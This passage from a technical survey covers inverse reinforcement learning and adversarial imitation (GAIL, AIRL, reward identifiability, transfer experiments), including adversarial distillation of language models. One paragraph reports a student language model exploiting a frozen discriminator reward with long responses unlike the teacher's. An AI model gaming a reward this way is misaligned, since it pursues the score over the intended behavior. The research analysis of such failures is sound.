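### Later versions for control tasks

Much of the later work made GAIL more efficient or more stable. Discriminator-Actor-Critic (DAC), by Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues (2019), is off-policy. It reuses old experience from a replay buffer, so it needs less new experience.

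A buffer might also make the discriminator more reusable, since it keeps being trained on the clumsy behavior of past learners. Luo and colleagues tested a version of GAIL with a buffer, similar to DAC, under varied gravity. They trained new policies on each learned reward and measured how often it matched the true reward on whether an update had improved the policy, where chance would score 0.5. Adding the buffer raised the match rate from 0.26 to 0.65 on a four-legged robot and by smaller amounts on two others, but lowered it from 0.63 to 0.33 on HalfCheetah. With the buffer, the discriminator compares the expert with an average of past learners, which is a broader reference but still comes from one training run.

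Two recent methods keep the discriminator as a training signal but change other parts of the algorithm. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) uses a language model to search for a better formula for turning the discriminator's output into a reward. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) adds a second training term based on the teacher's actions. In both, the discriminator's comparison still includes the learner, so neither method gives a reason to expect a reward that stays useful after training.

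### Adversarial imitation of language models

Researchers have recently applied the same idea to language models, often to train a small "student" on the responses of a stronger "teacher". In the formulation Sun and van der Schaar describe, the state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the transition appends the token to the text. These dynamics are known and never change, so experiments with language models can't test a change like the swapped door. They can still show whether a discriminator can be reused as a reward for new prompts or new models.

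In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained student models on about 200,000 responses from a teacher, GPT-5-Chat. Their discriminator compares a teacher response with a student response to the same prompt, and its score for the student's response is the reward. On held-out prompts judged by GPT-4o, a 14-billion-parameter student trained this way scored 52.1, compared with 50.6 for supervised copying and 51.7 for the teacher. On three other sets of prompts, copying gave little or no improvement, while the students trained against the discriminator kept improving.

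Chi and colleagues also tried the discriminator as a fixed reward. They trained it against a frozen student, then froze it and trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the reward with responses of up to 1,300 tokens that no longer resembled the teacher's. Training stayed stable for thousands of steps when the discriminator kept learning. Other fixed reward models can be exploited too, but the failure suggests that the good results depended on constantly updating the discriminator.

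The mathematics is the same as in GAIL. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) proves that the best score for a response is the log ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's, plus a constant for each prompt. In the paper's example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20%, while the student does the reverse. The score gap in favor of A is 2.77, and by the same formula it would shrink to zero once the student matched the teacher. To slow these shifts, the method fills half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier versions of the student. This improved results by 1 to 2 percentage points over using only the current student, but the algorithm still returns only the student model.

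Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, ran into the 0.5 problem while training models to reason from expert answers. Their discriminator, which they call a critic, is a reasoning model. As the policy approaches the expert, a critic that judges single answers can only guess at random, and they observed unstable training. They replaced it with one that compares an expert answer and a policy answer side by side and can declare a tie. On a number puzzle, accuracy was 13.7 percentage points above the best baseline without an answer checker. However, the new critic cannot score an answer to a question unless it also has an expert's answer to that question.

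Two papers offer evidence about which features these discriminators learn. *Limitation Learning* (2025) applied GAIL to dialogue and found that the highest rewards went to replies made of a word and a question mark. In *Right in the Right Way*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026) used human examples to train a model to fix bugs in code. With only the discriminator's reward, the model learned to make small, human-looking edits but did not fix more bugs. When they multiplied that reward by the result of the unit tests, accuracy rose from 50% to 65% and the edits stayed small. The discriminator had learned the style of the human fixes but not what makes a fix correct. If it had learned that, Damani and colleagues reason, it would have worked as a substitute for the tests.

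The clearest example of a reusable reward comes from a method that changes the discriminator's task. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) adapts AIRL to written reasoning. It labels the model's reasoning as negative only if the final answer differs from the expert's, and as positive otherwise. Expert reasoning with errors inserted is also negative. The two classes would therefore still differ even if the learner were perfect. The best version of the learned reward trained better models than supervised copying in seven of nine settings. The same reward raised accuracy by up to 17.4 percentage points when used to choose among 16 sampled solutions, and it transferred to other tasks and models in most tests. However, the labels come from checking final answers, which a robot's demonstrations do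 not usually provide.

*rePIRL* (2026) also aims to learn a reward, here for the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning, using the classical IRL framework. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) uses the link between action probabilities and advantages to recover a reward for every token from an ordinary cloned language model, without a discriminator. The dynamics stay fixed in text generation, so such a reward keeps its meaning. But in the two-door example, the same method would return the source advantages, −0.008 for "left" and −0.254 for "right", and an agent re-optimized on them in the target would keep walking into the left door.

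## Why one expert in one environment does not fix the reward

The reward built from the expert's advantages in the source environment leads an agent into the wall after the swap. It is still a correct answer by the definition of IRL, because the expert is optimal for it in the source environment. The true reward and infinitely many others are correct for the same reason.

### Potential shaping

Reward designers also encountered this ambiguity, because they often add extra rewards to guide a learning agent, and a careless addition can change which policy is best. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) give the example of a simulated bicycle that received a reward for riding toward a goal and no penalty for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

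Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of addition that cannot do this. The designer chooses any function Φ of the state, called a potential, and adds

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move from s to s′. If Φ is higher near the goal, riding toward the goal earns a bonus, but riding away costs as much, so circling is no longer profitable.

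Over a whole path, the added terms cancel in pairs. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁), and the second step, after discounting, contributes −γΦ(s₁). If Φ is zero once the episode has ended, only −Φ(s₀) remains. Every path from the same starting state therefore loses the same amount under any dynamics, so the ranking of policies stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, can change which policy is best in some environment.

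Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the same holds for entropy-regularized agents. Shaping lowers the value of every action in s by Φ(s), so the differences between action values, and therefore the action probabilities, don't change. In IRL, an observer therefore cannot tell a reward from a shaped version of it by watching the expert.

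### When a shaping term is written into the actions

Shaping is harmless under every dynamics only if the bonus depends on the state the agent reaches. Many IRL methods infer a reward r(s,a) that does not take the next state as an input. Such a reward can still include a shaping term, averaged over the next states that each action leads to in the source environment. If the dynamics change, that average no longer matches the states the agent reaches, so the shaping may no longer be harmless.

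In the two-door example, let Φ be the expert's own values, 0.508 in S and 1 in G.

| Move | True reward | Shaping term | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to G | 0 | 0.5 × 1 − 0.508 | −0.008 |
| S to S (into the wall) | 0 | 0.5 × 0.508 − 0.508 | −0.254 |
| G to the end | 1 | 0 − 1 | 0 |

Suppose the agent in the target environment receives the shaped reward for each move. Going right leads to G there, so it earns −0.008, while going left hits the wall and earns −0.254. The agent correctly goes right 92% of the time.

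An observer in the source environment could also write the same reward as a function of the action, with −0.008 for left and −0.254 for right. In the source, both versions give the same reward for everything the agent can do. In the target environment, the action-based version still gives −0.008 for left, and the agent goes left 92% of the time.

Fu and colleagues make the same argument for any deterministic environment. A shaping term in a state-action reward is no longer valid once an action leads to a different state. Luo and colleagues give this as one reason why rewards from adversarial imitation fail to transfer, along with the discriminator's dependence on the learner.

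Making the reward depend on the next state does not solve the problem, because some transitions never happen in the source. Going right never leads to G there, so a reward of −100 for that transition fits the demonstrations as well as a reward of 0. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version. For any two transition laws and any choice of a number for each state-action pair, some reward fits the expert perfectly in the source and has exactly those numbers as its expected rewards in the target wherever the dynamics have changed. Without a restriction on how the reward may depend on the next state, the demonstrations therefore guarantee nothing about the parts of the environment that changed.

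### Every reward that fits the expert

Cao and colleagues worked out exactly which state-action rewards fit an entropy-regularized expert. Suppose an observer has unlimited demonstrations, and so knows the expert's policy π and the dynamics T exactly, and also knows γ and λ. For any function v of the state, the reward

f(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s,a) v(s′)

makes π the optimal policy, with v as its value function. Every reward that fits the expert has this form.

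The proof substitutes f into the formula for the optimal values, V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ). If V = v, the terms for the next state cancel and Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s). The action probabilities sum to 1, so Σ exp(Q(s,a)/λ) = exp(v(s)/λ) and the formula returns v(s). Because γ is below 1, the formula has only one solution, so v is the value function. The optimal policy, exp((Q − V)/λ), therefore equals π.

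The two terms with v are a shaping term, with Φ = −v, averaged over the source dynamics. When the expert randomizes in this way, shaping of this kind is therefore the only ambiguity left in a state-action reward, but it is large. For example, a grid of 100 cells with four possible moves has 400 unknown rewards. The expert's four probabilities in each cell add up to one, so they provide three independent numbers per cell, or 300 in total, which leaves 100 free values. In general, n states and k actions give nk unknown rewards and n(k − 1) independent probabilities, which leaves n free values, one for each state. More demonstrations make the probability estimates more precise but don't reduce the number of free values.

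*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to general state and action spaces, including continuous ones. The reward is still determined only up to shaping, and is unconstrained in situations the expert never encounters. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses least squares to pick one reward from those that fit, and proves how accurately a finite dataset recovers it. This guarantee applies to the reward the method picks, which may not be the expert's.

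The count also assumes that the observer knows λ and γ. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) point out in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that behavior does not reveal the scale of the reward separately from λ. An expert with twice the rewards and twice the λ acts the same way. Identifying γ takes further assumptions or other data.

### The same formula gives the clone and the true reward

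The simplest choice is v = 0, which gives the reward λ log π(a|s). By the theorem, its value function is zero in the source. In fact it is zero under any dynamics. The transition law enters the formula for V only as a weight on the values of the next states, so if those values are zero it drops out. What remains is

V(s) = λ log Σ π(a|s) = λ log 1 = 0.

The optimal policy is then exp(λ log π(a|s)/λ), which is π(a|s). Re-optimizing on this reward therefore returns the clone in every environment, no matter how long the agent trains.

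This proof assumes that the new agent has the same λ as the expert. With no bonus for randomness, the agent would choose the path whose actions are most probable under the expert's policy, with later steps counting less. In the two-door target, it would still go left forever, because that reduces its total reward by only 0.016, while going right once reduces it by 0.254.

If v is instead the expert's true value function V, the formula returns the true reward. The term λ log π is the advantage, Q − V. Adding V gives Q, and subtracting the discounted value of the next states leaves r. The reward that transfers perfectly and the reward that reproduces the clone differ only in v, whose n values the demonstrations do not determine.

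Further tests in the source would not help to separate the true reward from the log-policy reward. Van der Laan and colleagues prove that the log-policy reward gives the correct difference in value between any two policies in the source. For example, a policy that always goes left earns 0.5 there under the true reward, and one that always goes right earns 0. Under the log-policy reward they earn −0.008 and −0.508, also a difference of 0.5. In the target, going right earns 0.5 more than going left under the true reward but 0.24 less under the log-policy reward.

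*Beyond Imitation* trains a language model on the log probabilities of a cloned model, relying on the fact that, in the source environment, the average update is the same as it would be for the underlying reward. This is safe for text, but for a robot, an IRL method could pass every check in the laboratory and still produce a clone. Fu and colleagues showed that, without further structure, a discriminator that classifies single state-action pairs converges to the log-policy reward. In several of their transfer tests, this reward simply encouraged copying the expert.

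### Six rewards for two doors

With the numbers from the two-door example, the formula becomes

- r(S, left) = −0.008 + v(S) − 0.5 v(G)
- r(S, right) = −0.254 + 0.5 v(S)
- r(G) = v(G).

The table shows six choices of v. An agent optimizing any of these rewards goes left 92% of the time in the source, like the expert. The last column shows how often it goes right after re-optimizing in the target.

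| v(S) | v(G) | Reward for left | Reward for right | Reward in G | Goes right in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.008 | −0.254 | 0 | 8% |
| 0.254 | 0.5 | −0.004 | −0.127 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.508 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 92% |
| 0.508 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | under 0.1% |
| 0 | −1 | 0.492 | −0.254 | −1 | under 0.1% |
| −1.492 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 92% |

The top row is the log-policy reward, and the row with v(G) = 1 is the true one. Halving the true values leaves the agent indifferent in the target. Two of the rewards transfer worse than the clone. One gives 0.5 for going left and nothing for reaching G. The other penalizes G, but its reward for the left door is large enough to outweigh the penalty in the source. After the swap, both agents stay at the left door, where they can collect the reward repeatedly.

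If an IRL algorithm returns a single reward, that reward must be in this set. If nothing in the algorithm's design favors a particular v, the reward it returns depends on details such as the neural network's initialization or the penalty on large rewards. The algorithm could imitate the expert perfectly in the source environment and still return the reward in any of these rows.

### Restricting the form of the reward

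The usual remedy is to make an assumption about the reward that rules out some of the candidates. Economists who study repeated choices fix the reward of one action in every state, for example by setting the reward of an outside option, such as not buying anything, to zero. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) says that the reward to be transferred is defined only after the researcher has fixed such a normalization.

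Any normalization of this kind is harmless in the source, but in the target it has to match the true reward. Suppose the designer sets the reward to 0 both for going right and in G, where there is nothing to choose. The procedure then returns the reward that gives 0.5 for the left door, and with that reward the agent almost never goes right in the target. If the designer instead sets the reward in G to 1, the procedure returns the true reward, but then the designer has supplied the goal.

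A state-only reward is a less specific assumption. It requires the reward in S to be the same for left and right, without saying what it is. Setting the two expressions equal gives v(G) − v(S) = 0.492. If x is the reward in S, the state-only rewards that explain the expert are exactly

r(S) = x and r(G) = 2x + 1.

The number x stays free but doesn't affect behavior. It adds a reward of x at every step forever, with the rewards from G onward collected at once as 2x, since x + x/2 + x/4 + … = 2x. These additions contribute the same total whatever the agent does. Under each of these rewards, the agent therefore goes right 92% of the time in the target.

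Some reward functions in this family give G no higher reward than the other state. With x = −1, the reward is −1 in both states, as in the last row of the table, and the agent heads for G because the episode ends there. It will do the same in any layout where G remains the only way out.

The state-only restriction solves the two-door problem, but it is an assumption about the expert that does not come from the data. A second expert might not care about G and just prefer the left door, with a true reward of −0.008 for left and −0.254 for right. Its demonstrations would be the same as the first expert's. After the swap, this expert would still go left 92% of the time, so the clone would transfer perfectly, while the state-only reward would send the agent to the wrong door. To conclude from the demonstrations that the expert was trying to reach G, an observer must assume that experts care about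 where they end up and not about which action takes them there.

The demonstrations can sometimes show that this assumption is false. Cao and colleagues give the exact condition for a state-only reward to fit. For any two actions a and b in the same state, the values v must satisfy

λ log(π(a|s)/π(b|s)) = γ Σ [T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,b)] v(s′).

The two-door example has only one such equation, and some v always solves it, so the expert who likes the left door passes the test. Suppose there were a third action, walking backward through the left door, which leads to the same place as walking forward. For those two actions the right-hand side is zero, so a state-only expert would use both equally often, and an expert who nearly always walked forward would fail the test. In an environment with many actions and few states, the equations far outnumber the unknowns, so an expert with other motives is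 unlikely to pass by accident. If no v solves the equations exactly, Cao and colleagues suggest a least-squares solution, which keeps the dependence on actions small.

*Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead narrows the set of candidate rewards by assuming that the reward is sparse or low-rank, though it describes state-only rewards as usually better suited to transfer.

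How precisely the reward must be known depends on where it will be used. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that exact transfer to all dynamics within some range, however small, requires knowing the reward up to a constant. They say this can be achieved by restricting the class of rewards, as AIRL does with its state-only reward, or by observing experts with the same reward under sufficiently different dynamics. Villin and colleagues develop the second approach by having the learner choose the dynamics in which it observes the expert.

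### An expert who always takes the best action

All of this assumes an expert who randomizes in the way that entropy regularization predicts. In the two-door example, we can infer how much worse the right door is because the expert chooses it 8% of the time. An expert who always takes the best action reveals only which action that is, so more rewards fit the expert's behavior.

Skalse and colleagues describe this larger set with inequalities. A reward r fits if there is a function Ψ, which acts as its value function, such that r(s,a) plus the discounted average of Ψ over the next states equals Ψ(s) for the expert's best actions and is less than Ψ(s) for all others. The reward of a bad action can therefore be lowered by any amount without changing the expert's behavior. Among state-only rewards in the two-door example, the condition r(G) = 2x + 1 loosens to r(G) > 2x. With any of these rewards,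 the agent still goes through the right door in the target.

The log-policy reward has a counterpart here, noted by Cao and colleagues, that is positive for the expert's action in each state and zero for any other action. If the positive value is the same in every state and the episode never ends, copying the expert gets the maximum reward at every step under any dynamics. The observer also has to assume that the actions the expert avoided were worse. Otherwise a reward of zero everywhere fits every expert, because it makes all actions equally good.

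The lost information matters when a change in dynamics alters a trade-off. Suppose γ = 0.5, and an expert always visits café A, one step away, and never café B, three steps away. If only the cafés carry rewards, the observer can infer that 0.125 r(B) is less than 0.5 r(A), so r(B) is less than four times r(A). If a new door then puts both cafés one step away, the observer cannot tell which one the expert would choose. An entropy-regularized expert would sometimes have walked to B before the change, and the observer could have inferred r(B) from how often it did.

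## AIRL and the attempt to separate the goal from the path

The state-only restriction solves the two-door problem when an observer knows the dynamics and the expert's exact action probabilities. AIRL applies the same restriction to tasks such as running, where the learner has only recordings and a simulator to practice in. Like GAIL, it trains a policy against a discriminator, but Fu and colleagues gave the discriminator a form that lets the designer extract a reward after training.

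### A discriminator that contains the policy

AIRL's discriminator is

D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the learner's own probability of taking the action. The algorithm already knows this number and fills it in, so training the discriminator only changes f. The log odds of this discriminator are

log D − log(1 − D) = f − log π(a|s).

Once the learner matches the expert, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere in both GAIL and AIRL. This leaves nothing to use as a reward in GAIL, but in AIRL, D = 0.5 requires exp(f) = π(a|s), and by then π is the expert's policy. So f equals the log of the expert's action probabilities, which for an entropy-regularized expert is the advantage divided by λ. Fu and colleagues use λ = 1, which makes f the advantage itself. In the two-door example, f is −0.08 for left and −2.54 for right, and multiplying by λ = 0.1 gives the same advantages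 as before, −0.008 and −0.254.

Putting the learner's action probabilities, π, into the discriminator also makes f depend less on the current learner. GAIL's reward favored the left door when the learner chose at random and the right door when it went left 98% of the time. With the best possible discriminator, f is 2.46 higher for left than for right in both cases. How often the learner visits a state still affects f, but it shifts f equally for all actions in that state.

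However, an f without further structure is only the log-policy reward, and re-optimizing on that reward reproduces the cloned policy. Kang (2026) points out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that this reward contains no new information, because fitting the expert's choice probabilities directly, as behavior cloning does, gives the same numbers. If AIRL finds the expert's goal, it is because of an assumption about the form of f, not because it trains against a discriminator.

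### The training loop

AIRL grew out of GAN-GCL, a method whose discriminator compares whole trajectories. Fu and colleagues found that this gave very noisy estimates, so they compared single transitions instead. Training alternates between the discriminator and the policy, as in GAIL, but the reward for each of the learner's transitions (s, a, s′) is log D − log(1 − D), which equals f − log π(a|s). Fu and colleagues used TRPO to update the policy on the robot tasks.

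The average of −log π over the policy's actions is the policy's entropy, so the learner maximizes f plus a bonus for randomness. The theory assumes that the expert maximizes this same objective.

To reduce the kind of forgetting that affects GAIL's discriminator, Fu and colleagues also train on the learner's transitions from the previous 20 iterations.

Nothing guarantees that this loop converges. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the discriminator's update matches a standard IRL update if f is already the advantage function of some reward, but f may never be an advantage function during training. The result helps explain why AIRL often works, but it does not prove that the algorithm reaches the point where D = 0.5.

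### Splitting the advantage

To get a reward that is more than a record of the expert's choices, Fu and colleagues restrict f to

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

g and h are learned functions of a single state. The designer hopes g will represent the reward and h will capture everything else that makes one action better than another in the source environment.

This can work because the expert's advantage has the same form. If the dynamics are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state, then

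A(s,a) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Setting g = r and h = V therefore reproduces the advantage exactly. In the two-door example, the expert's preference for the left door then comes entirely from h, because only that door leads to the more valuable state in the source. The reward of 1 for reaching G is in g. After the doors swap, the designer trains a new policy on g, and that policy learns values for the new layout.

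The split between g and h fails if g can depend on the action. Then g = log π(a|s) with h = 0 fits as well as the true reward does, and so do infinitely many mixtures of the two. AIRL with an action-dependent g is still a good imitation method, but nothing in its training selects the true reward.

### When the split is unique

Fu and colleagues define a disentangled reward as one that yields the same optimal policy as the true reward under every dynamics in some set. They prove two theorems about such rewards.

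Theorem 5.1 assumes that the true reward depends only on the state and that the source environment satisfies a condition called decomposability. If IRL finds a state-only reward that explains the expert in that environment, that reward equals the true reward up to a constant, so it is disentangled for all dynamics.

Theorem 5.2 is the converse result, that a reward disentangled for all dynamics must be state-only. This holds for rewards of the form r(s,a). If the dynamics send every action in a state to the same next state, an expert who cares only about states has no preferred action, so r(s,a) must be the same for all of them. But the theorem as worded also covers rewards that depend on the next state, and it is too strong for those. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the true reward leaves the best policy unchanged under any dynamics, even though the sum is not state-only.

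Decomposability is a condition on which states can follow which. Two states are linked if some state, possibly one of the two, can reach either in a single step. Linking is transitive, so if s₁ is linked to s₂ and s₂ to s₃, then s₁ is linked to s₃. The environment is decomposable if every state is linked to every other.

The proof for AIRL, Theorem C.1 in the paper, shows why links matter. Suppose training has succeeded, so that f equals the advantage:

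g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s).

Moving the terms in s to one side leaves γ(V(s′) − h(s′)) on the other. The terms in s are the same whichever action the expert takes, so V − h must have the same value at every state that can follow s. Because the links connect all the states in the environment, V − h is the same everywhere, so h is V plus some constant c, and g is r plus (1 − γ)c. Adding a constant to the reward doesn't change the best policy as long as episodes don't end early.

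Suppose a robot on a checkered floor moves one square in any of four directions at each step and cannot stand still. Every move changes the color it stands on, so black squares are linked only to black squares and white only to white. AIRL could add a bonus to g on all black squares and an equal penalty on all white ones. In the source environment the robot alternates between colors, so these additions have the same total on every path from a given square. But if the target environment lets the robot stand still, it can stay on a black square and collect the bonus at every step. A single wall in the source environment would prevent this, because a robot that bumps into it stays put, which links the two colors.

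The end of an episode can also break the links. In the two-door example, only G leads to the end, so the end is not linked to S or G. This is why the number x stayed free among the state-only rewards r(S) = x and r(G) = 2x + 1. That freedom did no harm while G was the only way out, but it matters if the target has a third door that ends the episode immediately. With x = −1, every step has a reward of −1, so the agent leaves by the third door, whereas under the true reward it would go to G. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* notes that AIRL's training objective leaves out the state after the end of an episode, so the algorithm cannot learn a reward for it.

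Theorem C.1 also requires deterministic dynamics. Suppose the left door sticks and opens only half the time. The advantage of going left is a single number, but f includes h(s′), so f takes one value when the door opens and another when it sticks. These values are equal only if h is the same in S and G. But then f would also be the same for left and right, which contradicts the expert's preference, so no choice of g and h gives D = 0.5 everywhere. Fu and colleagues suggest treating f in such environments as a noisy one-sample estimate of the advantage, but they prove nothing about what g then becomes.

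Kang sums up the requirements as a state-only reward, deterministic dynamics, enough links between states, and training that reaches the exact solution, and shows how the recovery fails when any one is missing. A designer can enforce only part of the first requirement, by making g state-only, and cannot control whether the expert's own reward is state-only.

### The 2017 transfer experiments

Fu and colleagues began with small random environments of 16 states and four actions. They drew the transition probabilities at random and gave a reward of 1 for acting in one particular state. State-only AIRL recovered this reward up to a constant, while AIRL with an action-dependent g recovered a shaped advantage. When they drew new transition probabilities and re-optimized, the policy trained on the state-only reward was optimal, but the one trained on the action-dependent reward was only slightly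 better than acting at random.

The other two environments are the maze with the moved opening and the four-legged ant with its two front legs disabled. The table gives average scores over five runs in the changed environments.

| Method | What carries over | Maze | Disabled ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL | Action-dependent reward | −40.2 | −44.8 |
| GAN-GCL | State-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 |
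| AIRL | Action-dependent reward | −31.2 | −41.4 |
| AIRL | State-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 |
| GAIL | Frozen policy | −29.9 | −58.8 |
| TRPO | True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 |

In the maze, state-only AIRL came within 0.4 points of a policy trained on the true reward, the clearest success in the paper. The new policy could only have scored this well by finding another route to the same goal.

The action-dependent version of AIRL scored −31.2 in the maze, about as bad as the frozen GAIL policy's −29.9. Comparing the two versions of AIRL is more informative than comparing AIRL with GAIL, because both versions trained a new policy in the changed maze. Only the version with the state-only reward reached the goal consistently, so retraining on an inferred reward was not enough, and the form of the reward made the difference. *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026) found a similar result on Arctic shipping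 routes, where AIRL's state-only g transferred best to newly trained agents, although that test changed the destination rather than the dynamics.

The state-only form was not enough either, since GAN-GCL failed with both kinds of reward. Fu and colleagues report that it learned poor rewards even for the original task. In the maze and ant tasks, AIRL's reward g was also restricted to a linear function of the state, while h was a neural network with two layers of 32 units. A linear g is too simple to encode a detailed path, so some of the transfer may be due to this choice. A linear g also suits the ant task, because a reward for forward speed is linear in the speed.

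The result is much weaker on the ant, where state-only AIRL reached 41% of the score that TRPO achieved with the true reward. The ant did learn to turn and crawl on its hind legs, which none of the other imitation methods managed. But Fu and colleagues' description of the transferred behavior as "optimal or near-optimal" fits only the maze and the small random environments.

The experiment did not test behavior cloning, the simplest form of copying, though it is often described as a win over copying. The only frozen policy in the table is GAIL's, which ran almost as well as the expert on a healthy ant. A good clone would probably have failed in the same way as GAIL's policy, since both methods approach the same policy when training succeeds.

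Fu and colleagues also measured plain imitation, with no change of environment, using 50 demonstrations per task.

| Method | Pendulum | Ant | Swimmer | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | −226.0 | 1,358.7 | 140.2 | 1,642.8 |
| AIRL, action-dependent | −204.7 | 1,238.6 | 139.1 | 1,839.8 |
| AIRL, state-only | −221.5 | 1,089.3 | 136.4 | 891.9 |
| Expert | −179.6 | 1,537.9 | 141.1 | 1,811.2 |

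The state-only version did slightly worse on three tasks and lost about half the score on HalfCheetah. One likely reason is that the standard HalfCheetah reward includes a penalty for large motor commands, which a function of the state cannot express directly. Restricting the reward to the state makes it portable but can make the imitation worse, so the designer has to choose between portability and better imitation before seeing the target environment.

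### A rank condition in place of decomposability

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) question the decomposability condition in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, using a counterexample with three states. State 2 leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probability 1/3 each, and the agent can never leave state 1 or state 3. The environment is decomposable because state 2 links all three states. But they find that the shaping function need not be constant in this environment, and conclude that AIRL cannot recover a disentangled reward.

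They propose a different condition. Let P be the matrix of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state when the expert chooses the actions, let I be the identity matrix, and let |S| be the number of states. The condition is

rank(P − I) = |S| − 1.

There must be exactly one group of states, possibly the whole environment, that the agent eventually enters and never leaves. The counterexample fails this condition because it has two such groups, state 1 and state 3.

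The criticism of decomposability is correct for random dynamics. In their proof of Theorem 5.1, Fu and colleagues conclude that all states that can follow s have the same potential. When actions have random outcomes, the proof only shows that the average potential of the possible next states is the same for each action.

However, the rank condition does not fix this. Kang derives the condition that is needed. Let Δ be the difference between h and the true value function. A wrong state-only g can still fit the expert if, in every state, the average of Δ over the next states is the same for every action. The demonstrations determine the reward up to a constant only if no non-constant Δ has this property. Checking this requires comparing actions, which cannot be done from P because it has already averaged over them.

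Two small examples show that the rank condition is neither sufficient nor necessary for identifying the reward up to a constant. In the first, there are two states, and every action leads to either state with probability 1/2. The rank condition and decomposability both hold, but all actions have the same effect, so the expert chooses at random whatever its reward is, and its choices don't show which state it prefers. In the second, state 2 of the counterexample has three actions, each leading to a different state with certainty, and the expert picks them equally often. P is the same matrix as in the counterexample, so the rank condition fails. But the expert's indifference now shows that all three states are equally good, which fixes the reward up to a constant.

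The random environments of the 2017 paper easily pass Kang's test. Four actions give three equations in each of the 16 states, or 48 equations for 16 unknown values of Δ. Because the transition probabilities are drawn at random, only a constant Δ solves them all. This may explain why AIRL recovered the reward there, although Theorem C.1 does not cover these environments because their actions have random outcomes.

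### How often the rank condition holds

P is unknown in realistic tasks, so Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) treat it as a random matrix in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For each state, they draw a positive random number for every possible next state and divide each number by the total to get probabilities. They then study the singular values of P − I, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches space in different directions. The rank of P − I is the number of nonzero singular values.

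They prove that exactly one singular value is zero and that, as the number of states grows, all the others lie within order |S|^(−1/4) of 1. The rank condition then holds with high probability and by a wide margin. Simulations with 900 and 2,500 states match this result. They represent obstacles by setting some of the probabilities to zero. A few obstacles make little difference, but in a simulated maze the singular values moved further from 1 as the barriers became wider.

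In a real maze, the agent moves only to neighboring cells, but this model gives it some chance of jumping from any state to any other in a single step. There is therefore never more than one group of states to get trapped in. The jumps also keep the smallest nonzero singular value close to 1, so the rank condition holds by a wide margin. For an agent that steps left or right at random around a ring of 900 cells, the condition still holds, but that value is only about 0.00002.

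Zhang, Zhou and Zhou conclude that the conditions for transfer are usually met, and that poor transfer must come from the reinforcement learning algorithm inside AIRL. The matrix analysis gives little support for this, because it assumes an unrealistic environment and tests a condition that does not determine whether the reward can be recovered. Experiments give better evidence that the algorithm matters.

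### Training with PPO, then with soft actor-critic

Several groups had replaced TRPO with soft actor-critic (SAC), a more data-efficient algorithm that reuses old experience and adds an entropy bonus, and found that the resulting rewards transferred poorly. Zhang and colleagues confirmed that SAC improves imitation. On four simulated robots in their source environments, AIRL with SAC learned faster and reached higher returns than AIRL with PPO.

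For transfer, they recommend using PPO inside AIRL to learn the reward, then SAC to train the new policy in the target environment. They tested this on five transfers:

- from a maze with an opening on the right to one with an opening on the left
- from the same right-hand maze to one with several barriers
- from a maze with two barriers to the one with several
- from a healthy ant to one with disabled legs
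- from a healthy ant to one with legs twice as long.

They tested all four combinations of PPO and SAC for learning the reward and then training a new policy on it, and compared them with a frozen behavior cloning policy and a policy trained with SAC on the true reward, with five runs each. Learning the reward with PPO and training the new policy with SAC did best overall, and came close to the true-reward policy in all five transfers. Rewards learned with SAC transferred poorly whichever algorithm trained the new policy. The frozen clone, which was missing from the 2017 table, did worse than PPO followed by SAC in every transfer.

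Zhang and colleagues saved rewards at random points late in training, between 4 and 5 million steps for the maze and between 9 and 10 million for the ant, and all of them worked well, so the result did not depend on a lucky stopping point. The choice of algorithm in the target environment did matter. When PPO also trained the new policy, the combination stood out only in the first maze, although the reward came from the same procedure.

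Why SAC spoils the reward is less clear. Zhang and colleagues first blamed the entropy bonus. They prove that a state-only reward r′ learned with SAC satisfies

r′(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s′)] − f(s) + γαE[log π(a′|s′)].

Here f is an unknown function of the state (not the f in the discriminator), α is the weight of the bonus, and π is the expert's policy in the source. The last term makes the reward depend on how the expert acted under the old dynamics, and AIRL should remove this dependence.

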